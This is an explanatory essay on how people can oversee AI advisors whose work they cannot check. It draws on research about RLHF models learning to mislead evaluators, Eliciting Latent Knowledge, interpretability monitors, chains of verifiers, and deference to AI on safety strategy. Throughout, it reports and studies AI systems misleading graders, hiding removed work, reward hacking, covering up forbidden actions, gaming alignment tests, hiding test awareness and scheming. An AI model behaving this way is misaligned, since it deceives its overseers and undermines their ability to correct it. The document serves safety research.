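Consistency checks, like those on long-range forecasts, can catch some shared errors without an answer key. The company can give both graders a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". If both graders accept both statements, they share an error. But suppose both graders accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those 10 they also accept the true one. The check catches those six errors but misses the other four, where both graders accept only the false statement.

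Changing the form of the task can also make errors less alike. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models write precise descriptions of what a program should do. Among pairs of wrong descriptions, 25.2% had the same wrong meaning when both were in the same formal language, and 21.9% did when they were in different ones. On a second set of problems, the share fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. For the billing company, one grader could work from the customers' bills and the other from the accounts.

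### People who grade what they can't check

A human grader doesn't share the advisor's training, but the advisor's explanation may still persuade them. This is a particular risk with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares two rewards for training a model to answer questions or write programs. The first was an imperfect stand-in for human approval, and the model learned to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. The model earned the second only when its answer was correct or its program passed every test. With this reward, the model became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The reward didn't depend on how well the question-answering model explained its answers, so evaluators often marked them as "unsure". A company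 that kept the model its staff approved of more could easily have discarded the better one.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%. In a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements. A billing advisor that learned to write this way might report that "every scheduled batch completed successfully" without mentioning the batches it had removed from the schedule.

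The company can measure this as it would any other leakage, using past migrations with known results. It could give every rater the records but show only some of them the advisor's explanation. If those raters pass more of the failed migrations than the others do, the explanation is influencing the label.

### When only the advisor knows

Separating the grader from the report doesn't help if the grader would be wrong anyway. Suppose the new system's status page shows that every bill went out, but the page is displaying an old copy of the data. Only the advisor has worked this out, by reading the code. An engineer who never reads the advisor's report would look at the status page and mark the migration as a success. The advisor would then score worse for telling the truth, even though leakage is zero.

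In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. People watching the camera would still see a diamond, but the AI may represent the theft internally because that helps it predict what happens next.

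People could train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" by rewarding correct answers in cases where they are sure of the truth. This training could produce either a *direct translator*, which reports what the AI knows, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person who saw the camera footage would believe and reports that. Both would get the same score on 10,000 training questions that people can answer correctly. Their answers would differ only when people are mistaken, which is when the owner of the vault most needs the truth.

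More questions of the same kind can't distinguish a system that translates the AI's knowledge from one that predicts what a person would say. Christiano and colleagues considered favouring the simpler system, in the hope that it would be the translator. But if the AI represents the world very differently from people, translation could be the more complicated task. They examined several such proposals and found a possible counterexample to each.

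These are worst-case arguments, and an actual model might well learn to translate. Overseers also have some ways to test whether it did. The billing company could build a copy of the system with a misleading status page, have the advisor's answer graded by a rater who doesn't know about the trick, and then check whether the advisor mentioned the fault. If the advisor's answers exposed many kinds of tricks, that would be evidence against its being a human simulator. But the test covers only tricks that the engineers can invent.

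### Reading internal activity

Overseers might be able to use an advisor's internal activity to tell whether it is reporting what it knows when they can't tell from its answers. A language model represents what it is processing as lists of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds the results to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers choose the weights using statements they already know to be true or false.

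Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with the models' own answers and found that probes lowered the rate of false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. The whole improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors (0.28 against 0.25). When the probes were wrong, they also more often accepted the false statement and rejected its opposite, so contradictions exposed a smaller share of their errors.

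The researchers also trained detectors to find false claims among claims that two models had both accepted. On familiar kinds of data, the best detector ranked a randomly chosen false claim above a true one 82% of the time. On new datasets, this fell to between 64% and 66%, where guessing would give 50%. This drop matters because an overseer mostly needs help with unfamiliar questions.

Probes also face the difficulty that Christiano and colleagues described. People can train a probe only on questions they can answer, so the probe may learn to detect what people would believe instead of what the model represents as true.

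Other tools work without a list of true and false statements. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a set of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Both models were rewarded according to how accurate the reconstruction was. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This matters because an advisor might behave well only in rehearsals.

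The training rewards descriptions for allowing a good reconstruction and doesn't directly reward them for being faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. The model that writes the descriptions also starts out as a copy of the model it describes, so its descriptions aren't entirely independent evidence.

Anthropic relies on such tools more than it used to, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives two reasons. First, newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning (Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models), so reading what they write may catch less. Second, Anthropic has to investigate why its models have misbehaved, as when they tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking".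 Anthropic uses these tools as the basis for monitors that it runs on models in use, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A complete account of a model's workings is also unlikely to arrive soon. Lindsey's team has moved away from that goal. Google DeepMind's team did so a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Researchers are making progress on narrower tools. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect an internal signal that accompanies cheating on a task, although Goodfire sells such tools.

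A warning from such a monitor would give the billing manager good reason to look again at the advice, but the absence of a warning would be weak evidence that the advice was honest. Developers also have to keep the monitor out of training. If they rewarded the advisor whenever the monitor found nothing wrong, training could favour any behaviour that avoided a warning, and the advisor could learn to influence the monitor as it had other graders.

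### Advisors that verify the next advisor

AI advisors may soon know far more than the people who check them. One proposal is for people to verify a first advisor by hand, then have it verify a second, more capable one, which verifies a third, and so on. People would never have to check a system much more capable than one they already trust.

At each step, the new advisor must be able to give good advice and to find faults in a successor that knows more than it does, and it must report the faults it finds. An advisor could pass every test on billing questions and still be bad at judging other advisors, so each verifier has to test that ability too.

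The standard of judgement must also stay the same. Della Penna suggests measuring how often a small change in the wording of a company's rules changes its decisions. If each advisor restated the rules for the next, and each restatement changed 2% of decisions, ten restatements could change up to 20%. Every verifier should therefore work from the original text.

Even small error rates add up. Suppose 20% of newly built advisors have a serious flaw, and a sound verifier misses 10% of those but never rejects a good advisor. About 2.4% of the advisors it approves will be flawed, since 0.02/(0.02 + 0.80) = 0.024. After ten steps, the chance that at least one flawed advisor has got through is

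$$1 - (1-0.024)^{10} \approx 22\%.$$

From that point on, the verdicts come from a verifier that nobody should trust.

The 10% figure assumes that the verifier's blind spots are unrelated to its successor's flaws. That is unlikely if the successor learned from the verifier's outputs or from the same data. In the earlier example of two graders, a correlation of 0.3 raised the share of missed errors from 10% to 49%. With that miss rate, the chance that a flawed advisor passes verification within ten steps rises from 22% to about 69%. The miss rate may also grow along the chain if each new advisor is further ahead of its verifier than the last one was.

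Checks that don't depend on the previous advisor can slow this down. If people using different evidence caught half the flaws that each verifier missed, the 22% would fall to about 12%. The company could also use each verified advisor mainly to look for faults in the next one, and have people check what it finds. An engineer would lose an afternoon to a mistaken objection, but a mistaken approval could corrupt every later step. This works only as long as people can recognise a fault once an advisor points it out.

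## How people respond to an AI's advice

Most of the methods described so far end with a person deciding whether to accept what an AI has said. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how well people decide this. The most informative ones compare how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well people do with the AI's advice.

### Whether people and AI do better together

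*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that this depended on which was stronger. When people were stronger, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

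A person who is less accurate than an AI advisor can make the results worse by overruling it. Suppose an advisor answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions about the billing system correctly, and the manager overrules ten of its answers. If the manager picks the ten no better than at random, about nine of them were right, so the number of correct answers falls from 90 to about 82. Overruling helps only if more than half of the overruled answers were wrong, which is hard to achieve when only one answer in ten is wrong.

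Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect among studies from 2022–23. The same three researchers have since repeated the review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read the papers. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Results also varied widely. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), for example, people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone.

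Dividing the work between an AI and people can also improve accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI and paid online raters check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and the raters' majority verdict on 80.6%. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Giving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

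This method needs a confidence measure that is lower when the AI is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gained only 0.4 points from it in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, partly because their model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared human raters with Claude Sonnet on 3,957 questions like those an overseer of AI might face, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Groups of three raters answered 62.5% correctly and Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but they were often right on different questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of settings, the best rule for choosing between them still scored an average of 0.3 points lower than the better source alone.

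Shi and colleagues also tried helping the raters by showing them up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each. Overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7%), but on the questions that Sonnet itself got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. There was a similar drop with a different kind of help from Gemini. Raters also recognised fewer unsafe plans with the two kinds of help (81.2% and 84.9%) than without help (89.7%). The experiment didn't isolate the effect of the help, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, this loss matters even when overall accuracy is steady, because a person can correct the AI only where it is wrong.

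### When explanations help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets someone check the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. If it highlights a path, anyone can follow the path and see whether it crosses a wall. A list of the features that most influenced the AI wouldn't let them check the answer, even if it accurately described the AI's reasoning.

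Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people working with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they didn't. In the remaining three, the AI's answer and confidence were enough to produce the gain without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results had been published.

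Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, provide a direct test. They gave 308 US adults hard yes-or-no questions, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, or both, and recorded how often people agreed with it:

| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
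|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

In one study, explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. The study used questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones. Most participants never opened a source. When they did, they rejected wrong answers 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they didn't. Participants also agreed with fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%).

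An AI's explanations can lead people to abandon a correct answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience who had chosen correctly switched to the AI's wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time when it came with a text explanation.

Jain and colleagues got better results by withholding the AI's conclusion. On the 280 difficult sentences, some raters saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, a simple form of debate, made no measurable difference in either case.

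In a later round, evidence no longer helped the raters, and the AI's full output, which included its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. By then the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The billing manager could still read the relevant logs and contract clauses before the advisor's conclusion, but should check from time to time that this still helps.

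### Confidence, agreement and professional style

In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw an AI's verdict and confidence did worse than unaided raters on sentences where the AI was wrong. The AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and was low on all 280 sentences, which should have led the raters to be careful.

How an AI words its advice may affect how much people rely on it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...". *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images. The researchers tried a permanent warning, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but people generally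 got no better at judging when to rely on the AI, and some became more confident after judging badly.

People also read too much into agreement between an AI's assessments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that assessed the photographs and the specifications separately. Its combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. People followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed, but seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions. Participants couldn't have known that agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right, and in other settings it may. But an advisor could exploit this tendency by presenting two analyses of the same vendor brochure as independent support.

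A professional tone can also make advice more appealing. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, wrote the same financial recommendations in the styles of an AI assistant, a financial planner and an online forum. When 285 US adults compared the three versions, 47.4% ranked the planner's style first, 29.1% the forum's and 23.5% the AI's. The planner's style did about as well without a label identifying the writer (47.8%). Every version gave the same recommendation, so the study can't show whether style makes people accept bad advice. It also measured what people said they would do, not what they did. An AI can easily imitate a planner's measured tone, so the tone is poor evidence of a planner's knowledge.

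### Persuasion and flattery

If an advisor becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate, people's acceptance of its advice is weaker evidence that the advice is good. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model's justifications help readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to give less helpful justifications. In one small model, training on preferences between answers made errors harder to catch. Before that training, raters who read the justification caught 72% of the school-mathematics errors they would otherwise have missed, and afterwards they caught 60%.

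The raters in those tests were AI models. In a small check, 19 students judged mathematics answers correctly 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one. Rewording justifications to express the right amount of confidence didn't make errors easier to catch. For mathematics, comparing several of the model's solutions and pointing out where they disagreed did help. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because the comparison gave readers something new to check.

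Flattery is harder to notice, because a flattering advisor tells people what they already believe. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that models' justifications can flatter people at the expense of the truth. Suppose the manager is 60% sure that the new billing system is the better choice. If an independent advisor that is right 80% of the time agrees, the manager should become about 86% sure. If the advisor would have agreed with either choice, the manager should stay at 60%, but hears the same "yes". Asking for advice before revealing a preference gives the advisor less to echo.

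### Forecasting with an overconfident assistant

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with an AI assistant. One group's assistant followed the methods of superforecasters. The researchers told another group's assistant to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both stronger assistants improved people's accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. When the researchers excluded one question that had an outsized effect on the results, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

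Deliberately bad advice may have helped because the advisor's errors can cancel a person's own. Suppose the true chance that the migration finishes on time is 70%. The manager would have said 40%, and an overconfident advisor says 95%. If the manager averages the two, the forecast is 67.5%, much better than either. But a manager who would have said 80% ends up at 87.5%, further from the truth. The gain in the experiment therefore doesn't show that people saw through the overconfidence. The best AI forecasters have also improved greatly since 2024, so a layperson who adjusts their forecasts is now more likely to be less accurate than the AI.

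### Trust after successes and failures

Experiments that last a few minutes can't show how trust changes as results come in. Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, interviewed 12 designers at a Japanese advertising company that had used an AI scoring system for more than four years. The system predicts how well an advertisement will perform, and designers have to revise a design until it scores higher than the campaign's best current advertisement. They can later see how their work actually performed.

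One designer trusted the system more after an advertisement did well and less after one did badly. Another first aimed for the highest possible score, but after watching the results decided that passing the required mark was enough. A third lost all trust when a picture of the Earth exploding scored highly in a campaign aimed at women. All of them kept using the system because the company required it, so an overseer can't treat continued use as a sign of trust.

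The interviews don't show whether people's trust matched the system's actual accuracy, and most of the researchers work for the company that developed it. Judging a system by a few recent results is also risky, because a short record depends heavily on luck.

### How far this applies to experts

Many of these findings come from people recruited online for short tasks. Kim and colleagues' participants typically finished in about 15 minutes, and Kapadia and colleagues' survey took about as long. Participants had little at stake and no coworkers to consult. An engineer who has maintained a billing system for a decade would know more about the subject and have a stronger reason to check the AI's advice.

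Expertise seems to protect people only partly from relying too much on an AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another experiment, recruiters given a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one.

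Experts also reject good advice. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve an expert's decision only when it contradicts the expert's first judgement, and that resolving the disagreement takes time. They propose an advisor that learns where a particular expert tends to go wrong and what advice that expert is likely to accept. It gives advice only when the expected benefit justifies the time the expert would spend resolving the disagreement. In simulations based on real data, it added more value than standard advisors. But a model of what convinces a particular expert would also help an advisor mislead that expert.

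None of these experiments followed experts through a decision as long as the billing migration, with full records and a critic to consult. The company could run a smaller test on the kind of old plans it would use to test a critic, counting how many known errors its reviewers catch with and without the advisor's help. To detect a drop as large as Shi and colleagues found, from 36.7% to 20.6%, it would need about 120 independent errors in each condition.

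## Advice on strategy and safety research that no one can check in time

The billing company can test its reviewers on old plans because it knows which plans failed. An AI company that asks its best model whether it is safe to train a much more capable one has no such cases. It can make the decision only once, and a wrong answer might cause harm before anyone noticed the mistake. Even the outcome may not show whether the advice was right. If the company waits a year and no disaster follows, people will judge whether the delay helped by how dangerous they already thought the training was.

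Research on AI safety raises the same difficulty. An AI might report that a new training method prevents deception, and experts might disagree for years about whether the report is right. A company that acts on the report anyway is practising *deference*, which means acting on an AI's judgement when people can't check it.

### What deference asks of an AI

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers the extreme case, in which AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors, handling outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and deciding on strategy. He would much prefer to have more time, but he thinks a developer in a hurry may have no better option, because people can't keep up with AIs that work many times faster.

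The AIs would have to be *corrigible*, meaning that they follow the orders of a designated group of people, are honest with that group, and let it correct them or shut them down. They would also have to make a real effort on work that nobody can grade. A model that had learned to write plausible but shallow research plans would fail this requirement even if it weren't hostile.

The AIs would also need good judgement where feedback is poor or absent, and the ability to do confusing, half-philosophical research. Greenblatt suggests aiming for the level of the best human experts on safety. Those experts disagree sharply, but he thinks judgement comparable to that of any one of four he names (Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares) would probably be enough. Mistakes might make the work several times slower, but the AIs could run many lines of research at once and use experiments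 to settle some of the disputes. This argument is one of the weaker steps in the account. If one of the four is right that a certain approach ends in catastrophe, an AI that reasons like another of them might take that approach before any experiment could show the danger.

The advisor would have to keep all these qualities over a long period. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies working for months at perhaps 50 times human speed, which comes to a decade or two of human time.

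Greenblatt mostly sets aside *scheming*, in which an AI hides its own goals and behaves well until it can pursue them. He also assumes that developers have dealt with tampered training data, hijacking by attackers, and AIs that act differently because they know they are being tested. His tests are therefore for an AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone but might still give bad advice. These assumptions are large, and he expects schemers to pose most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare.

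He would defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the task requires, partly to reduce the risk of scheming. These AIs would already be much faster than people and could study whether to build something smarter.

### Whether AIs would improve their successors

The first AIs wouldn't have to be perfect if each generation made the next one more trustworthy. Greenblatt calls the range of starting points from which this would happen the "Basin of Good Deference".

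The total risk of error in the earlier chain of verifiers depends heavily on whether such a basin exists. With a constant 2.4% chance of error at each step, the total over ten steps was about 22%. If every generation halved the chance of error for the next, the total would be only about 5%. If the chance instead grew by a fifth at each step, because more capable successors are harder to judge, the total would be about 48%. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin is real, but he says it is unclear how it works or how hard it is to reach.

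Making successors trustworthy also takes time, and a less careful rival may catch up in the meantime. If the first AIs are sufficiently aligned, wise and competent, Greenblatt puts the chance that the AIs manage the risks at ">90%?" (the question mark is his) with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month. He doesn't estimate the chance that the first AIs will meet that condition, and says he is very uncertain how anyone would. If that chance were 50%, and failing to meet the condition always ended in disaster, the 90% would fall to 45%.

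### Training for truth-seeking

To train an AI to do research that people can't do themselves, Josh Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) proposes rewarding the way the AI investigates. If people instead reward the answers they agree with, the AI will learn to repeat their mistakes.

1. Developers give AI agents research questions on which the graders have no strong opinions. Clymer's example is how student loan policies will affect university enrolment, as opposed to whether guns should be legal.
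2. The graders don't need to know the answer. They score how well an agent responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties.
3. Developers train several agents under slightly different conditions to form a "parliament" of advisors.
4. When the company faces a question such as whether to release a model, the parliament does the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, then gives a combined answer.

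The advice only has to be better than what people would have concluded without it. Clymer compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who can't place the stone on the target but can keep it moving in the right direction.

The proposal works only if, as questions get harder, the agents remain good at finding things out and keep reporting what they find. Clymer thinks any AI capable enough to be dangerous will probably remain good at finding things out. Whether it will keep reporting what it finds is less certain, because an agent that learned to make its reasoning look reasonable to graders would have scored just as well in training. Such an agent might learn a great deal about the minimum wage and then tell politicians whatever suited their ideology. Clymer accepts that the method fails if the agents start out badly misaligned, and hopes that otherwise they would monitor and correct one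 another.

Recent evidence is much better for the first kind. Clymer proposed checking whether agents make superhuman forecasts and whether they discover key results in major fields. The best AI forecasters now roughly match the best human teams on short-range questions, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. But people can eventually check the answers in both cases. A commenter on a later essay about AI advisors observed that AIs can become superhuman where data and feedback are plentiful, as in games, mathematics and coding, while lagging in philosophy and long-range strategy.

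The evidence on honest reporting is mixed. Honesty scores on the MASK leaderboard rose steeply between some successive models. But Greenblatt points out that recent leading models exploit flaws in their instructions or scoring in actual use as well as in training, which suggests that bad habits generalise too. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report. She also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a wave of misalignment incidents. This evidence doesn't rule out that honest reporting can carry over to questions nobody can grade, but no one has shown that it does.

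Commenters on Clymer's post doubted the plan for other reasons. One argued that an AI could tell original research from work that people can evaluate, unless developers withheld so much knowledge that it became a poor researcher. Another objection was that most trained agents would be neither faithful nor scheming. Their goals might be unsettled or depend on their surroundings, and a group of such agents could drift in any direction. Clymer replied that human institutions also contain people with conflicting goals and still tend to correct themselves over time. That is somewhat reassuring, but people have far less experience with how groups of AIs go wrong than with how humans do. AIs with similar training may also share errors that debate in a parliament would not reveal.

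Companies can get a lot of help from AI without going this far. Greenblatt suggested in the same discussion that AIs with no interesting ideas could speed up safety work by five to ten times if they could complete week-long programming and machine-learning tasks cheaply. A commenter answered that this would require such tasks to make up more than 90% of the work. The arithmetic supports much of that objection. Research would go ten times as fast if AIs did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, but only twice as fast if AIs did half of it.

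### Tests with withheld answers

A company can grade an advisor on hard questions if it knows the answers and the advisor doesn't. Clymer suggests keeping everything after 2020 out of a model's training data, then seeing how much of the alignment research from 2020 to 2025 the model can rediscover. Leaks of later information into the training data would spoil this test, as they do forecasting tests on past events. Greenblatt suggests training a model from scratch on data with a very early cutoff if filtering proves too difficult. But the company would then be testing a different model from the one it wants advice from.

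Testing an advisor on unpublished research avoids the need for retraining. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, have unpublished work that Greenblatt thinks may resemble the hardest research people would want to hand over. Testers could give an advisor the original question and see whether it reproduces the findings or improves on them. There is little such research, though, and matching the findings shows only that the advisor agrees with those researchers, who could be wrong.

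Greenblatt expects the most thorough tests to come from other fields. String theory, for example, has a long history of human research, so its experts are better placed to judge whether an AI is making progress when it starts with only the field's early, confused ideas. Such tests would take a lot of work to set up. They would also be less informative about strategy, which he considers harder to test with historical examples.

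A company could test strategic advice on old decisions by giving the advisor only the documents available at the time, asking what it would have done, and comparing its choice with what happened. But good decisions sometimes turn out badly. If the option that looked best on the evidence turned out better 65% of the time, an advisor that always chose it would be right in 65% of cases, and one that guessed would be right in 50%. Telling them apart would take about 85 independent decisions, by the same standards as the earlier comparisons of forecasters. The outcome is also known only for the option that leaders chose, so someone has to guess how the rejected one would have gone. Judges could grade the advisor's reasoning before learning the outcome, which keeps luck out of the grade but requires judges who can recognise good strategic reasoning.

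Greenblatt also proposes weakening the oversight on purpose. Developers would train a model using graders who can check only short, simple tasks, then have better graders examine its work on longer ones. Suppose the model misreports its results on 2% of week-long projects, 4% of month-long projects and 8% of four-month projects. The rate doubles each time projects become about four times as long. If that trend continued, it would reach about 32% on projects of just over five years, but the developers couldn't check that figure. A training method would be more reassuring if its error rate stayed at 2% however weak the graders were than if it only did well with good graders.

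Another of his tests checks whether an AI makes a real effort. Developers take an AI they have never trained to forecast, give it a large budget, and ask for the most accurate forecasts it can produce. An AI that was really trying might train a copy of itself to forecast and work out how far to rely on that copy. If developers had already trained the AI to forecast, a good score would show ability but would be little evidence of effort.

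The company could also run a large trial, perhaps spending one month on it if the AIs are to work for five months after deference begins. At 50 times human speed, each copy would do about four years of work in that month. But Greenblatt says the main difficulty is checking such work, since people may need many months or even years to evaluate several years of conceptual research. Tests also become less informative when a company keeps changing its model until it passes, so the company needs a separate set of tests that it hasn't used for tuning.

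Evaluators already use some tests as substitutes for research that is hard to check. METR (2026), an independent group that assesses AI models, lists a task in open-ended research and report-writing and a benchmark of conceptual argument in its summary of an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used these tests to supplement its main evidence, which was information from Anthropic and background knowledge of earlier models.

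### Would advisors recommend slowing down?

One of the most valuable things a trustworthy AI advisor could say might be that AI companies should stop and wait. Goldhaber argues in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* that advisors would counsel against an *intelligence explosion* if, and only if, it was actually dangerous. In an intelligence explosion, AIs build more capable AIs and progress rapidly accelerates. His argument assumes that people trust the advisors, that the advisors have reliable ways of finding the truth, and that different advisors and their users can trust one another's reasoning.

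In one of Goldhaber's scenarios, people around the world consult such advisors and learn that they stand to lose from an uncontrolled explosion. They also know that everyone else is hearing much the same thing, and this shared knowledge leads a large majority to support stopping the race. In the other scenario, governments use advisors to understand their rivals' incentives and find agreements that each side can verify. Goldhaber doesn't want anyone to build advisors that favour a particular policy, because people would then have no reason to trust them.

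Wei Dai argues in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* that AIs with better strategic judgement might realise that neither they nor people are ready to build superintelligence, and then help people arrange a global pause. Dai thinks improving AIs' strategic competence may be easier than making them good at philosophy, because the goal is clearer and strategy builds on skills that are easier to train. These AIs would make their case through advice and argument. If they instead refused to work on more capable systems, companies could treat the refusal as misbehaviour and train it away. Dai warns that the approach would backfire with misaligned AIs, since better strategy would help them take over.

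Companies could also train an AI to stop giving the advice. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber's follow-up, warns that developers have an incentive to remove an AI's concerns about AI development. One commenter on Dai's post feared that developers would punish accurate risk assessments and succeed in biasing the model against them. The model might then sincerely report that the risk was low, so a test for lying wouldn't detect the bias. Goldhaber proposes testing an advisor's habits of reasoning. An outside tester could also show the advisor the same safety evidence twice, attributed once to its own developer and once to a rival, and compare the verdicts. That would reveal favouritism towards the developer but not a general bias towards building more AI.

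Even sound advice may have no effect on a company that dislikes it. Greenblatt describes leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no risk. An advisor that correctly estimated the risk wouldn't change such leaders' minds, because they disagree with other people about what risk is worth taking. Greenblatt also expects companies to be uncomfortable with an honest AI that tells their staff the company has been reckless. A company gains nothing by asking for advice if it would go ahead whether the answer was yes or no. It could show that it was serious by publishing, before it asked, what it would do after each answer.

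Differences between advisors could also wreck a pause that most developers want. Suppose there are ten developers, and a single one that races ahead ruins the pause for the rest. Each values the possible outcomes as follows:

| This developer | All nine others pause | At least one other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Races | 3 | 1 |

Pausing is the better choice if the developer thinks the chance that all the others will pause is above 50%. If each of the nine others is independently 95% likely to pause, the chance that all of them do is 63%. At 90% each, it is only 39%, and every developer would do better to race even though all of them would prefer a general pause. If one developer's advisor plays down the danger, so that racing while the others pause looks worth 5 instead of 3, that developer will race whatever it expects the others to do. Much of the hope in Goldhaber's follow-up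 therefore rests on shared institutions, such as structured debate, that could bring conflicting advisors closer together.

### An outside review of a company's safety claims

In August 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the risks from its own models. Its argument about misalignment is a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment the company doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The report also lists reasons the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It includes a review of the assessment by Claude, the company's own AI. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company had raised its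 rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

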